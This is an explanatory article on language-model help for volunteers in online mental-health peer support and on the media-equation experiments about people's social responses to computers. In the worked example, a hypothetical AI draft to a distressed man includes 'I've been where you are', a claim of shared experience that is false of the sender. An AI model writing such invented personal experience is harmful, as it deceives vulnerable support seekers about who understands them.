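# AI-drafted empathy in online peer support and the media equation

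## Online peer support and the ways AI can enter a reply

Online peer support is written help that people in distress get from other members of a forum, app or text service, most of whom are not professionals. A support seeker posts about a difficulty, and a peer supporter answers. The peer supporter is a volunteer and a stranger to the seeker, usually with little or no training. In recent years, researchers and a few platforms have added language models (programs that generate text) to this exchange. When a seeker reads "that must be so hard", a model may have written the sentence and a volunteer approved it.

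*‘In my experience …’*, a 2025 study of the language of such forums, takes over a definition of them as "online, primarily asynchronous text-based discussion platforms". Asynchronous means that the answer may come minutes or days after the post. Well-known venues include TalkLife, 7 Cups and Reddit communities such as r/depression, and some of them are very large. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, worked with 18 million pairs of post and reply from TalkLife alone. Reddit's r/mentalhealth had 20,000 members in 2016 and 530,000 in mid-2025, according to Glossop, Lindroos Čermáková and colleagues (2026), in *Who uses mental health support forums, and why?*

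### Who asks, who answers, and where it goes wrong

For *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health*, Lobban, Caton and colleagues (2025) surveyed 791 members of seven British forums. On their first visit, 69% had wanted help for themselves and 29% had wanted to help other members (they could tick both). In interviews, members described how people got better, stayed on and gradually began to answer others. Many also trusted advice from someone who had lived through the same trouble more than advice from staff.

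People turn to strangers online for practical reasons. In 2021/22, patients in Southport, the English district with the longest waits, waited an average of 229 days between referral to the state's free therapy service and first treatment. Some of the people Glossop and colleagues interviewed had come to a forum as a last resort after failing to get care, while others found it easier to type than to talk.

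The weak point of these forums is that too few people reply. Glossop and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of forum users never post. Getting no reply can hurt someone who has just taken the risk of posting. One member interviewed by Lobban and colleagues described how a day without an answer would feel: "See, people aren't responding to me. This is further evidence."

Some of the majority who read without posting would like to reply but do not know how. For *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who take part in online mental health communities. Eight called themselves mainly observers and said this was because they were uncomfortable writing supportive replies. The sample was small and made up of volunteers for a study of a writing tool, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Human-AI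 Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*. In their trial of HAILEY, a tool that suggests changes to a supporter's reply, 91 of 300 TalkLife members reported trouble writing responses.

Training for peer supporters is uneven, and accounts of it conflict. *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself* (2025), a study of peer support in Singapore, lists TalkLife among services with trained volunteers, but the 2020 TalkLife study describes the platform's supporters as well-intentioned and untrained.

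That study also measured how much empathy the replies contained. Its scheme looks for three things in a reply:

- an emotional reaction, such as "I feel really sad for you"
- an interpretation, which puts the seeker's feelings or experience into words, such as "This must be terrifying"
- an exploration, which asks about something the seeker has not said, such as "Are you feeling alone right now?"

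Emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations each count 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong, so a reply can score from 0 to 6. A reply that only gives advice scores 0. Sharma and colleagues trained software on about 10,000 hand-scored pairs of posts and replies and ran it over 235,000 TalkLife interactions. The average score was 1.09, roughly one weak gesture per reply. Supporters did not improve with practice. Over three years their emotional reactions fell by 36%, while interpretations and explorations stayed about level. Seekers seem to have cared about empathy, since they were 79% more likely to follow a supporter after a reply that scored at least 1 than after one that scored 0, though this is a correlation. The software also makes mistakes (its accuracy on TalkLife ran from about 80% to 87.5% across the three elements), but the average is so low that correcting modest errors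 would still leave it low.

Platforms therefore have two reasons to want help: more of their members might answer, and the answers might be better.

### One post, three kinds of help

Suppose a man posts this at one in the morning: "Got passed over for promotion again. I can't tell anyone at home, they're counting on the money. I feel stupid for even trying." Ana, a volunteer who has never been in his position, wants to reply.

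With an AI draft, Ana starts from an empty box and presses a button, as in PeerPen, a tool that Kim and colleagues built inside a copy of Reddit's interface. The model receives the man's post and nothing from Ana. It returns a complete reply, perhaps: "I'm so sorry. Being passed over again must really hurt, and you are not stupid for trying. I've been where you are. What would help most tonight?" Ana can send this, edit it or throw it away, but most of the choices in it have already been made. The draft responds to the hurt rather than the money or the secrecy, puts sympathy first and ends on a question. It also includes "I've been where you are", which is false of Ana, and she has to catch it. When they designed the tool, Kim and colleagues expected that a writer given a largely complete text would become its evaluator or editor. Koko, another peer-support service, has shown its volunteers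 drafts of this kind.

An AI revision starts later, when Ana has typed her own reply: "Don't worry, something better will come along. You should talk to your manager." She presses a second button. PeerPen's model writes an improved version in the background, and another pass splits the differences between the two texts into separate suggestions. One would replace the first sentence with "That must be crushing, especially when you can't talk about it at home." Another would insert "Are you feeling alone with this tonight?" Ana sees the old words struck through in red and the new ones in green, and she accepts or ignores each suggestion separately. HAILEY has similar insert and replace buttons. Ana had already decided to offer reassurance and then advice, but the first suggestion changes the content of her reply as well as the wording, because it replaces the reassurance with an acknowledgement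 of pain.

In practice, drafting and revision can be hard to separate. PeerPen lets a supporter generate a draft and then ask for improvements to it, and a supporter who accepts every suggested replacement may keep little of her own text.

AI coaching happens before the man's post arrives. The clearest example is Lend an Ear, a practice platform described in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 968 participants held three four-minute text conversations with a model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. In the coached groups, a second model then gave about 120 words of feedback on what the participant had written, and the participant went into the next conversation without help. The most common advice was to acknowledge feelings, hold back unsolicited advice and get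 the other person to say more. A coach like this might tell Ana that she reassures people too early. When she later replies to the man's post, she starts with an empty box and writes, "Again? That's rotten. Keeping it from everyone at home sounds lonely too. How are you holding up?" She chooses the topic, order and words herself, and the coach influences the reply only through her idea of what a good one looks like. In Lend an Ear, though, the people in trouble were simulated, so no real seeker received a coached reply.

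### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

Whether any of these replies is empathic depends on whether one assesses the supporter, the text or the recipient. In *The empathy cycle*, the psychologist Barrett-Lennard (1981) split an empathic exchange into phases. One person inwardly resonates with another, then tries to convey that understanding, and the other person may or may not take it in. He saw room for "considerable slippage" between the phases and expected measures taken at different phases to be moderately associated at best. Felt empathy is what the supporter understands, feels and cares about. Expressed empathy is what raters or software find in the words. Perceived empathy is what the recipient, or a reader put in that role, reports receiving.

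Ana's exchange shows that a reply's empathy score can rise without any change in the writer's feelings. She may feel for the man a good deal while typing "something better will come along". On the TalkLife scheme that sentence is probably a weak emotional reaction, worth 1, and the advice to see the manager adds nothing. If she accepts both suggestions, the reply has a strong interpretation and a strong exploration, worth 4.

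Kumar and colleagues found the same gap on a larger scale. Participants' scores on two questionnaires about their general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how empathically they wrote. After their conversations, 87% of participants thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the language models' scores agreed for only 9%. Kumar and colleagues call this the silent empathy effect. The use of language models for scoring is open to objection, although human judges who compared pairs of conversations mostly agreed with the models when the two scores were far apart. Participants also knew they were comforting a program, so they may not have felt what they would for a real person in trouble. Still, these results make it rash to take a clumsy reply as a sign that its writer does not care.

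Recipients and senders can also differ in how much empathy they see in the same exchange. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, oncologists and their patients rated the clinician's empathy in the same consultation. The two sets of ratings barely correlated (r = 0.12), and patients gave higher ratings. Only the patients' ratings were associated with their anxiety afterwards. Medical consultations differ from text messages between strangers, but these findings are a reason to care about perceived empathy in particular. It is also the hardest of the three to measure in peer support. Both TalkLife studies measured expressed empathy instead, because asking distressed people to rate the replies they receive carries ethical risks. Much of the evidence on perceived empathy therefore comes from experiments outside the platforms.

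Researchers also divide empathy by its content. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, separate three components and ask readers to agree or disagree with one statement for each.

| Component | What it is | What readers rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Recognising another person's state of mind | The author seems to detect the person's emotional state |
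| Emotional (or affective) | Sharing the other person's emotion | The author seems to experience similar emotions or situations |
| Motivational | Wanting to protect or improve the other person's wellbeing | The author seems motivated to engage empathetically |

A reader can judge expressed empathy from the text alone, and trained raters do so fairly consistently. In the 2020 TalkLife study, their average agreement was 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The seeker can also report perceived empathy, since it is their own experience. Neither the reader nor the seeker can observe felt empathy directly, so they have to infer it.

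The inference is safer for some components than for others. The man knows his own situation, so he can check whether a reply describes it accurately. If a reply mentions the secrecy at home, it is right about that, whoever wrote it. He can't check "it pains me to read this" or "I've been where you are" in the same way. The TalkLife scheme would even count a description of a similar experience as a strong interpretation whether the experience was real or invented. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) take the position that such models have no empathy in the psychologists' sense, but that people still perceive it in the models' text.

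Apart from its wording, a reply is also evidence that somebody read the post and took the time to answer. Kim and colleagues think that much of the value of peer support lies in an individual's choice to respond. That time and attention may be the best evidence a seeker has of the motivational component of empathy, and a button that produces a full reply in seconds weakens that evidence.

### Two questions

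The first question is whether the man would still feel understood after learning that a machine helped with the reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that he would. It reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, all of whom received AI-written responses to their own emotional situations. Participants rated the responses as less empathic when the label named an AI as the source. Some participants suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped with a response labelled as human, and that suspicion also lowered their ratings. The media equation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's claim that people respond to media socially and naturally, as they do in real life, suggests instead that he might still feel understood.

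The second question is whether the software makes Ana, the supporter, more capable or more dependent on it. Supporters on TalkLife did not learn to write more empathically through years of experience alone, so there is room for a tool that helps them do so. Ana might learn from the example of a draft, but she might also defer to it, accepting the machine's wording instead of using her own judgement about what to say. She could then lose a benefit of giving support, because forum members told Lobban and colleagues that working out advice for others had reminded them to use it themselves.

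Whether seekers accept AI help and whether it improves a supporter's own writing are separate questions. Seekers might know about the drafts and not mind them, while Ana, after a year of pressing the button, writes no better without it than when she started. She could also learn a great deal from an AI coach and write every word herself, yet lose the trust of a seeker who hears about the training. A trial that scores replies written with the tool switched on, using readers who don't know about it, answers neither question.

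## The media equation and the experiments behind it

Reeves and Nass, two communication researchers at Stanford University, developed the media equation long before software could write a consoling message. The computers in their first politeness experiments displayed plain text and a few buttons. Nobody could have mistaken one for a person, but participants were still polite to them. If people respond socially to such simple machines, a support seeker might respond to a kind sentence in much the usual way even after learning that a model wrote it.

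### The claim

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass claim that "media equal real life". They call a response to media social when people follow the rules they use with each other, such as politeness, and natural when people react to pictures as they do to physical things, for instance by attending to whatever seems to move towards them. Only social responses matter for written support.

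The media equation is a claim about what people do rather than what they believe. On this account, a person can be polite to a computer while thinking it absurd to do so, and afterwards sincerely deny having been polite. Reeves and Nass put little trust in surveys and interviews about media because people cannot report a response they don't notice.

They also reject the idea that only children, beginners or distracted people respond this way. They found social responses in every group they tested, including technology experts, and they write that "thinking will not make it go away". A few pages later they acknowledge that people can think their way around the response, but say that doing so takes effort, is hard to keep up, and tends not to happen when people are tired or busy with something else. They give the example of someone watching a frightening film who keeps repeating that it is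 only a movie, and who will be less scared but will lose track of the plot.

The two statements are consistent if people can know the facts without keeping them in mind. But the qualification makes the theory harder to disprove. When someone does not respond socially to a machine, a defender of the theory can always reply that the person must have been thinking hard about it, and Reeves and Nass offer no measure of effort that could test that reply.

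Reeves and Nass give an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of the 200,000 years they give for the existence of *Homo sapiens*, anything that behaved socially was a person, so there was no reason to check. They argue that people's brains evolved in that world and still tend to treat doubtful cases, such as computers, as human. As an illustration, they describe a hearing in the US Congress at which the puppeteer Shari Lewis had her puppet, Lamb Chop, give an opinion on television violence. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop. However, the experiments test the behaviour and not its origin, and a habit of courtesy learned in childhood would predict the same results.

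### Swapping a person for a computer

Reeves and Nass set out their method as a simple recipe. A researcher takes an established finding about how people treat each other, such as "people like to be praised by other people, even if the praise is undeserved", and replaces the second "people" with "computers" to get a prediction. Making the same substitution in the original procedure gives an experiment, for example with a computer tutor in place of a human one. The researcher then runs the experiment, analyses the data by the usual standards of psychology, and considers what the results imply for the design of media. By 1996 the evidence came from 35 studies. Those on computers make up the research programme known as CASA, short for "computers are social actors".

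Predictions made this way are definite and come from outside the theory, so researchers can't easily adjust them to suit the result. But any flaw in a borrowed finding carries over to the experiment based on it. Dourish, in a review also titled *The Media Equation*, objected that the borrowed rules were very broad and ignored the setting in which people act. He also noted that Reeves and Nass took all of them from social psychology and none from sociology or anthropology.

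### Are people polite to a computer?

The politeness experiment is based on people's tendency to answer more kindly when someone asks about themselves in person. Ed Koch, a mayor of New York, liked to ask people "How am I doing?", and they would probably give him a kinder answer than they would give a pollster asking about him. The answers to Koch would also be more alike than the honest ones given to the pollster, because tactful answers cluster around "fine". Reeves and Nass predicted both effects for a computer that asks about itself.

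They ran the experiment with 22 people, one at a time, in five steps:

1. Each participant sat down at a computer with a black-and-white screen, expecting to learn from it and then to evaluate it.
2. The computer displayed twenty facts about Americans, such as a poll finding that 30% of teenagers kiss on a first date. After each one the participant clicked to show how much they already knew. They believed that their answers determined what came next, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order.
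3. The computer gave them a test and marked it.
4. A message on the screen said that the computer had done a great job.
5. Half the participants then rated the session on that same computer, and half on another one across the room. The questions were identical. They asked how well each of 22 adjectives, such as "accurate", "friendly" and "helpful", described the session.

Participants who answered on the computer that had taught them gave it higher ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives, and their answers varied less. Both differences were statistically significant.

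The 22 adjectives are not separate tests, so the result on 20 of them is weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone who feels generous will give high ratings for both "friendly" and "helpful". Each group also had only about eleven people. Reeves and Nass give no average ratings in the book, so a reader can't tell how large the difference was. The narrower spread is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ratings have less room to vary as they move towards the top of a scale, whatever the reason they moved.

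Two reruns strengthen the case. In the first, Reeves and Nass replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, in case the other machine's position had affected the answers. People who answered on paper again gave less favourable and more varied evaluations than those who answered on the computer that had taught them. In the second rerun, a recorded voice presented the facts and praised the computer's performance. One group then heard the same voice ask for the evaluation, another heard a different voice on a different computer, and a third answered on paper. The pattern was the same, and the voice made people no more polite than text had. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) later reported two studies with this three-way design, one using text and one using voice, with 30 people in each. Both found the same result, though again with small groups.

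When the researchers explained their prediction afterwards, every participant in the original study said they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass took this as evidence that the response is unconscious.

In *Why I Study Computers to Uncover Social Strategies*, Nass reports that approval ratings rose at some companies when staff began evaluating software on the computers they worked on instead of on separate ones. This is an anecdote, since he gives no figures, but it comes from outside the laboratory and involves ordinary employees judging software they used every day.

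### Flattery

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested the rule about undeserved praise. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received praise they believed was sincere, flattery they knew was unrelated to their performance, or generic comments. Compared with people who got generic comments, the flattered group was still in a better mood, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and thought more highly of the computer. People who believed the praise was sincere responded much as the flattered group did.

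This experiment is the closest to the sentence "you are not stupid for trying" in the AI draft that Ana considered sending. The flattered participants knew that the praise was not based on an evaluation of their work, and it still affected them. It is unclear whether the effect was social. Pleasant words may simply improve a reader's mood, and a reader in a good mood may rate everything more highly, including the computer. A fortune cookie can have the same effect, and few people would call it a social actor. Each group also had only about fourteen people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between flattery and sincere praise.

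### Teammates and conformity

The effects of politeness and flattery appear in ratings. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) also measured whether people took a computer's advice.

Fifty-six students read that they had been stranded in a desert and ranked twelve items, such as a flashlight, a mirror and a quart of water, by their importance for survival. Each student then compared rankings with a computer. A fixed rule generated the computer's ranking from the student's, so the amount of disagreement was the same for everyone. An item the student had put second, for example, came fifth on the computer's list. The student and the computer then exchanged typed comments on each item. The computer's comments were the same for every student. The comment on the flashlight, for example, described it as the only reliable way to signal after dark. Finally, the students ranked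 the items again. A new ranking closer to the computer's counted as more conformity.

The researchers varied only the instructions, using the two main ways psychologists have found to make people feel part of a team. To vary shared identity, they told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the others that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". To vary interdependence, they told half the students that they would get the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count. Combining the two variables gave four groups.

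The table gives the *F* value for each measure. *F* compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. In an experiment of this size, a value above about 4 is statistically significant by the usual standard, and a value below 1 gives no sign of an effect.

| Measure | Sharing the computer's evaluation | Belonging to the "blue team" |
|---|---|---|
| Felt part of a team with the computer | 12.46 | 0.88 |
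| Felt similar to the computer | 10.64 | 0.02 |
| Felt cooperative | 27.90 | 0.02 |
| Felt open to its influence | 14.34 | 0.02 |
| Rated its information as good | 8.62 | 0.96 |
| Rated its information as friendly | 4.92 | 0.62 |
| Conformed to its ranking | 10.80 | 0.23 |

Students who shared the computer's evaluation changed their rankings more to match it. The *F* of 10.80 implies that this instruction accounts for roughly 17% of the variation in conformity once the effects of the team label are set aside, a large share for an instruction of a sentence or two. These students also rated the information as better and friendlier, although everyone had read the same comments.

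The conformity may have a more ordinary explanation, which is that a student whose mark depends on a partner has a practical reason to listen to that partner and perhaps to reach agreement, whether the partner is a person, a computer or a reference book. This incentive would not explain why the same comments seemed friendlier, but friendliness was the weakest of the seven effects.

The media equation does not easily explain why the "blue team" label failed. In studies of people, team badges and a team name on the door had been enough to make participants more open to messages from their own group, so the label should have worked with a computer too. Nass and colleagues argue that the manipulation was strong enough and the sample large enough. They suggest that a label might not work between people either if those people were told that they did not depend on each other. They may be right,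 but testing this would have required a group of students with a human partner, which the study did not include.

### Why Nass and Moon call the response mindless

If people deny that computers deserve courtesy but are courteous to them anyway, something other than belief must produce the courtesy. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, a review of these experiments, Nass and Moon (2000) adopt the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People apply a familiar social rule automatically when something about a situation triggers it, without asking whether the rule makes sense there. A computer that uses words, takes turns and does a tutor's job is enough like a person to trigger the rule.

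Nass and Moon support this with four groups of studies. In the first, people applied social categories to computers, for example by stereotyping them by gender. The second covers well-practised habits such as politeness and returning favours, and the fourth covers reactions to computers with different "personalities".

The remaining group concerns what they call premature cognitive commitment, which means accepting information at face value and not reconsidering it. Griffin describes the main experiment in a textbook chapter on *The Media Equation*. Everyone watched the same news stories, some on a television set labelled "News Television" and others on one labelled "News and Entertainment Television". Viewers of the "News Television" found the stories more interesting and informative. Viewers who watched on specialist sets even rated the clarity and colour of the picture higher. Dourish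 had a more sensible explanation, which is that viewers may have been applying their knowledge that specialist channels often do better work. This explains the ratings of the news better than it explains the ratings of the picture.

People can respond mindlessly and still be influenced by labels. In the television study, a label changed how people rated identical content, and they seem to have accepted the label without asking whether it was relevant.

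Nass and Moon reject the rival explanation that users sincerely believe the machine is human or has feelings, and the politeness experiment gives good reason to reject it. Reeves and Nass had deliberately recruited people with long experience of computers. All used one daily and many wrote programs, so they were among the people least likely to think a computer could be hurt. They also said they would not be polite to one.

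The other rival explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that polite participants may have been thinking of the person who wrote the program, whose feelings it is reasonable to spare. Reeves and Nass reply that no participant said they had thought of the programmer. They add that people who were thinking of programmers without realising it would have had to imagine a different one for each computer, but participants assumed that the same person had programmed both.

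The first part of that reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. Reeves and Nass believed participants who said they had not thought of a programmer, but treated participants' denials that they had been polite as proof that people don't know their own responses. Dourish was not satisfied either. He wrote that someone who crumples up a newspaper over an annoying article is not treating the newspaper as a social actor.

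An experiment can test this without relying on what people say about themselves. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants the same interaction but told some they were dealing with a computer and others with its programmers. If people think of the programmer anyway, the instruction should make no difference. It made a clear difference in the version Griffin describes, where people told to think of programmers rated the machine as less competent and less friendly.

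That counts against the programmer explanation, with two reservations. The computer called itself "I" in the programmer version and "this computer" in the other, which may account for some of the difference. And even if people in the other version were not thinking of a programmer, they may not have regarded the computer as a social actor, because they may not have been thinking about a source at all. The result is also an unexpected label effect, since people rated much the same tutoring lower when they believed humans were behind it.

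### What the experiments did not compare

The politeness experiments compared people who answered on one computer with people who answered on another computer or on paper. The flattery experiment compared three kinds of feedback from a computer, and the teammate experiment compared four sets of instructions about a computer. None of these experiments included a person in the computer's place. Gong and Nass (2007), in *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*, acknowledge that the whole line of research "primarily compared one computer to another".

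A little notation shows why it matters. Let *C*<sub>same</sub> be the average rating that people give a computer tutor when the questions appear on that computer, and *C*<sub>other</sub> the average when the questions appear elsewhere. Let *P*<sub>same</sub> and *P*<sub>other</sub> be the corresponding averages for a human tutor. The politeness experiments found that

*C*<sub>same</sub> − *C*<sub>other</sub> > 0.

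For media to equal real life, it would also have to be true that

*C*<sub>same</sub> − *C*<sub>other</sub> = *P*<sub>same</sub> − *P*<sub>other</sub>,

and nobody in these experiments measured either *P*. Suppose people would raise their ratings by three points out of ten to spare a human tutor's feelings and by one point for a computer. The experiment could have come out exactly as it did. Reeves and Nass relied instead on the older studies of people, which used different participants and tasks. Such a comparison can show that two effects run in the same direction, but it is a poor way to show that they are the same size.

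Shechtman and Horowitz made the missing comparison in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003). They had 130 students discuss the desert survival problem by text with a partner in another room. Half believed the partner was a computer program and half believed it was a fellow student, but everyone received replies from the same prepared scripts. The researchers counted statements that dealt with the relationship rather than the task, such as compliments, agreement, personal disclosures, advice, requests for the partner's opinion and hostile remarks. Students who thought they were writing to a person made 11.9 of these on average, compared with 2.8 for those who thought they were writing to a program. Students who believed in a human partner also wrote longer comments, at 35 words against 28. Two coders who did not know what a student had been told guessed it correctly from the transcript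 79% of the time.

Students showed some social behaviour towards the program, as the media equation predicts, but the figure of 2.8 was less than a quarter of that for the supposed student. Assertive students also got into hostile exchanges with a pushy partner when they thought it was a person, but stayed calm when they thought it was a program. The two groups rated the partner's expertise about equally, so a researcher who had used only that rating would have found no difference.

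*Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2007) found a similar split among 40 students who took a mock job interview. All heard the same distorted recording of a man's voice, but some believed they were hearing a person and others a computer. Students who thought the interviewer was human smiled during 13% of the questions and filled silences during 47%, compared with 8% and 28% for the others. Their ratings of the interviewer did not differ reliably. Aharoni and Fridlund warn that the study was too small to detect many real differences in the ratings, so what students believed about the interviewer may still have affected them. The two studies do show that believing one is dealing with a person can change behaviour when the words are the same.

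Most of the original evidence consisted of ratings. Nass's lecture slides, *Social Aspects of Human-Technology Interaction*, list "attitudes vs. behaviors" among the deficiencies of the media equation. The conformity result is one exception to the reliance on ratings. Another is *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), which found that people did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier than for a different computer. This is a measure of behaviour, although the comparison is again between two computers.

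Nass's slides also list the theory's reliance on evidence from the United States as a limit. When researchers repeated the reciprocity experiment in Japan, participants worked no harder for the computer that had helped them than for the other one. Nass's explanation was that people in a more collectivist culture return a favour to the group, and that a computer's brand marks its group. A further study supported this explanation, as participants repaid a second computer if it was the same brand as the first. The original design had missed this social response because it was based on an American idea of whom one owes a favour. Time is another limit, since some later attempts to repeat the early findings failed.

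Griffin's main criticism bears most directly on empathy. The experiments treat communication as one-way, with the computer displaying a message and the researcher recording the reaction. Many communication scholars see it instead as two people working out a shared meaning, and Griffin doubted that the media equation would extend that far. In the politeness, flattery and teammate experiments, participants rated a computer that acted as a tutor, a source of praise or a partner in a survival game. No participant told the computer about a personal problem or had to say whether they felt understood.

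## How far the theory holds and what it predicts for AI-drafted replies

Reeves and Nass expected people to respond socially to computers in any era and with any amount of experience, because brains evolve far more slowly than machines change. Other researchers have since repeated some of the experiments and revised the theory, which affects how much one can infer from it about comforting replies drafted by AI.

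### Repeating the politeness experiment

The closest replication is Heyselaar (2023), *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. She followed the original scripts with 132 people at a Dutch university. Of these, 74 rated the session on the computer that had taught them, and 58 rated it on an identical computer in the next room. In the original experiment, the average ratings were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Heyselaar got 5.7 on both, and the answers on the same computer were no more alike than those on the other.

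Her sample was large enough to rule out an effect of the original size, but by a rough calculation from her figures, a small politeness effect of up to 0.3 standard deviations would still fit the data. She also points out that people now tend to assume that computers share data over the internet, so participants may have been polite on both computers. The averages are consistent with that, since the rating on the same computer hardly moved between the two studies, while the rating on the other computer rose by more than a point. If people had simply stopped being polite to computers, the rating on the same computer should have fallen. But this is only a hint, because ratings from American students in the 1990s and Dutch students in 2022 aren't really comparable.

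Heyselaar prefers a different explanation, that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily mostly wrote documents and e-mails on them, and a computer that taught and praised its users was a novelty. She cites research in which children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage was gone after three weeks.

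An experiment with robots complicates this idea. In *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had 107 students chat with a humanoid robot for about 90 seconds about topics such as pets and favourite colours. The students then rated the robot aloud to the same robot, a different robot or a tablet. Their average ratings of the first robot's likeability, on a five-point scale, were 3.05, 2.78 and 3.09 respectively, with no reliable difference. Only five students had been in a robot experiment before, so the robot was presumably new to most of them, yet they were no more polite when giving their ratings directly to it.

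The chat may have been so short and pleasant that the students had no criticism to soften. Leichtmann and Nitsch think the politeness effect may exist but be much smaller than first reported, and may vary a good deal between situations. An online atlas of replications lists their study as the only recorded replication of the 1999 politeness paper by Nass, Moon and Carney, and marks it as failed.

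Whether Heyselaar's result applies to chatbots depends on whether chatbots still count as new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts her finding but argues that people should respond socially to chatbots because they are still emerging and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. Without a way to tell when a technology has stopped being new, it is easier to explain past results by novelty than to predict new ones. A fair test would compare people who talk to chatbots every day with people who rarely do. If Heyselaar is right, the daily users should respond less socially.

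### Recent tests with chatbots

*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeats, with small changes, a 2019 study of chatbots that represent a brand. A conversational, human-sounding style again gave people a stronger sense that somebody was there. But the effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm the chatbot seemed.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) looked at behaviour as well as ratings. German students answered eight personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship, and read a partner's answer after each one. Either real students or a language model playing fictional students had written the partner's answers in advance. About half of the 334 participants believed the partner was a person,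 and half believed it was an AI.

Students who thought their partner was an AI still came to feel closer to it, by 1.03 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.21 for those who thought the partner was human. Their final closeness was lower (3.72 against 4.17) and they wrote a little less (182 words against 198), but in both groups about 34% of the words were about themselves, their emotions and other people. No group answered the personal questions without a partner, so part of the rise in closeness may come simply from answering them.

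People also seem to like chatbots that resemble them, just as they like people who do. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, tested this with chatbots that imitated traits such as anxiety or extroversion. All 300 participants knew the chatbot was artificial. Other comparisons with real people give the theory less support. *One size fits all?* used a task that measures how considerate people are in small choices, and found that they were less considerate towards robots than towards humans.

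### Two revisions

Both of the main revisions try to explain why the effect appears in some studies and not in others.

In psychology, a "script" is a remembered sequence of behaviour that suits a familiar situation, such as ordering a beer. Nass and Moon held that people mindlessly use their scripts for dealing with humans when they deal with computers. In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) agree that much of this behaviour is mindless but argue that, after decades of practice, people have also learned scripts for dealing with machines. Someone may, for example, give a voice assistant curt orders without ever deciding that it has no feelings to hurt.

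This would explain Heyselaar's result quite well, since students in 2022 had presumably filled in many feedback forms on screens and had a routine for it. But a researcher can invent a machine script after the fact to explain almost any result. Gambino and colleagues admit that research into which scripts people have has barely begun, and they recommend following the same people over time. They also raise the reverse possibility, that people may come to treat each other like computers. A seeker who has read hundreds of warm messages from chatbots might skim a sympathetic message that Ana wrote herself, as they would a chatbot's.

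Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, emphasize the quality of the cues. They call a cue primary if it is enough by itself to make a machine seem like a social being. Their examples are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape. Secondary cues, which may or may not have this effect, include size, movement and language. The effect of language depends on its wording, though. A bottle labeled "drink me" may get more of a social reaction than one labeled "drink it", and friendly, informal language that refers to the speaker works better than cold, formal language.

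Lombard and Xu also argue that people treat a machine as human without thinking when it has many strong cues, but have to do so deliberately when it has few, as when a driver names a cherished car. A comforting reply on a forum is only text, so on this view it has few strong cues, and a reader who responds to it as if to a person is more likely to be doing so deliberately.

That is a more modest claim than Reeves and Nass's, and it doesn't fit all of their evidence. In the politeness experiments, plain text produced the effect and a recorded voice didn't strengthen it, although a human voice is a primary cue and text is not. Lombard and Xu also make their version hard to refute. They argue that treating machines differently from humans doesn't count against it, because people also treat children, strangers and friends differently from one another.

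### What the theory predicts for the seeker

Suppose the man who missed his promotion reads "Being passed over again must really hurt", and knows that a model wrote it. The media equation yields a prediction about him in four steps:

1. Warm wording is a social cue.
2. Social cues trigger social responses automatically.
3. Knowing that a machine produced the cue does not stop the response.
4. Feeling understood is one of the responses that warm wording triggers.

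If all four steps are true, people should still perceive some empathy in a reply after learning that an AI drafted it. The fourth step is an added assumption, since no one in the original experiments was asked whether they felt understood.

How much should survive is a separate matter. Let *H* be the average empathy rating of a warm reply when readers believe that a person wrote it. Let *M* be the average for the same reply when they know that a machine wrote it, and *N* the average for a plain reply, such as a list of tips, that they also know came from a machine. The weak form of the prediction is that some of the response remains:

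*M* > *N*.

The strong form is that nothing is lost:

*M* = *H*.

If the averages were *H* = 6, *M* = 4.5 and *N* = 3, the weak form would be true and the strong form false. An experiment that changes only the label on a single warm reply measures *H* − *M*, so it can refute the strong form. It cannot test the weak form because it includes no plain reply for comparison.

The slogan "media equal real life" expresses the strong form of the theory, but the original experiments support only the weak form because they compared computers only with other computers. Shechtman and Horowitz compared a computer with a partner participants believed was human, and their results count against the strong form.

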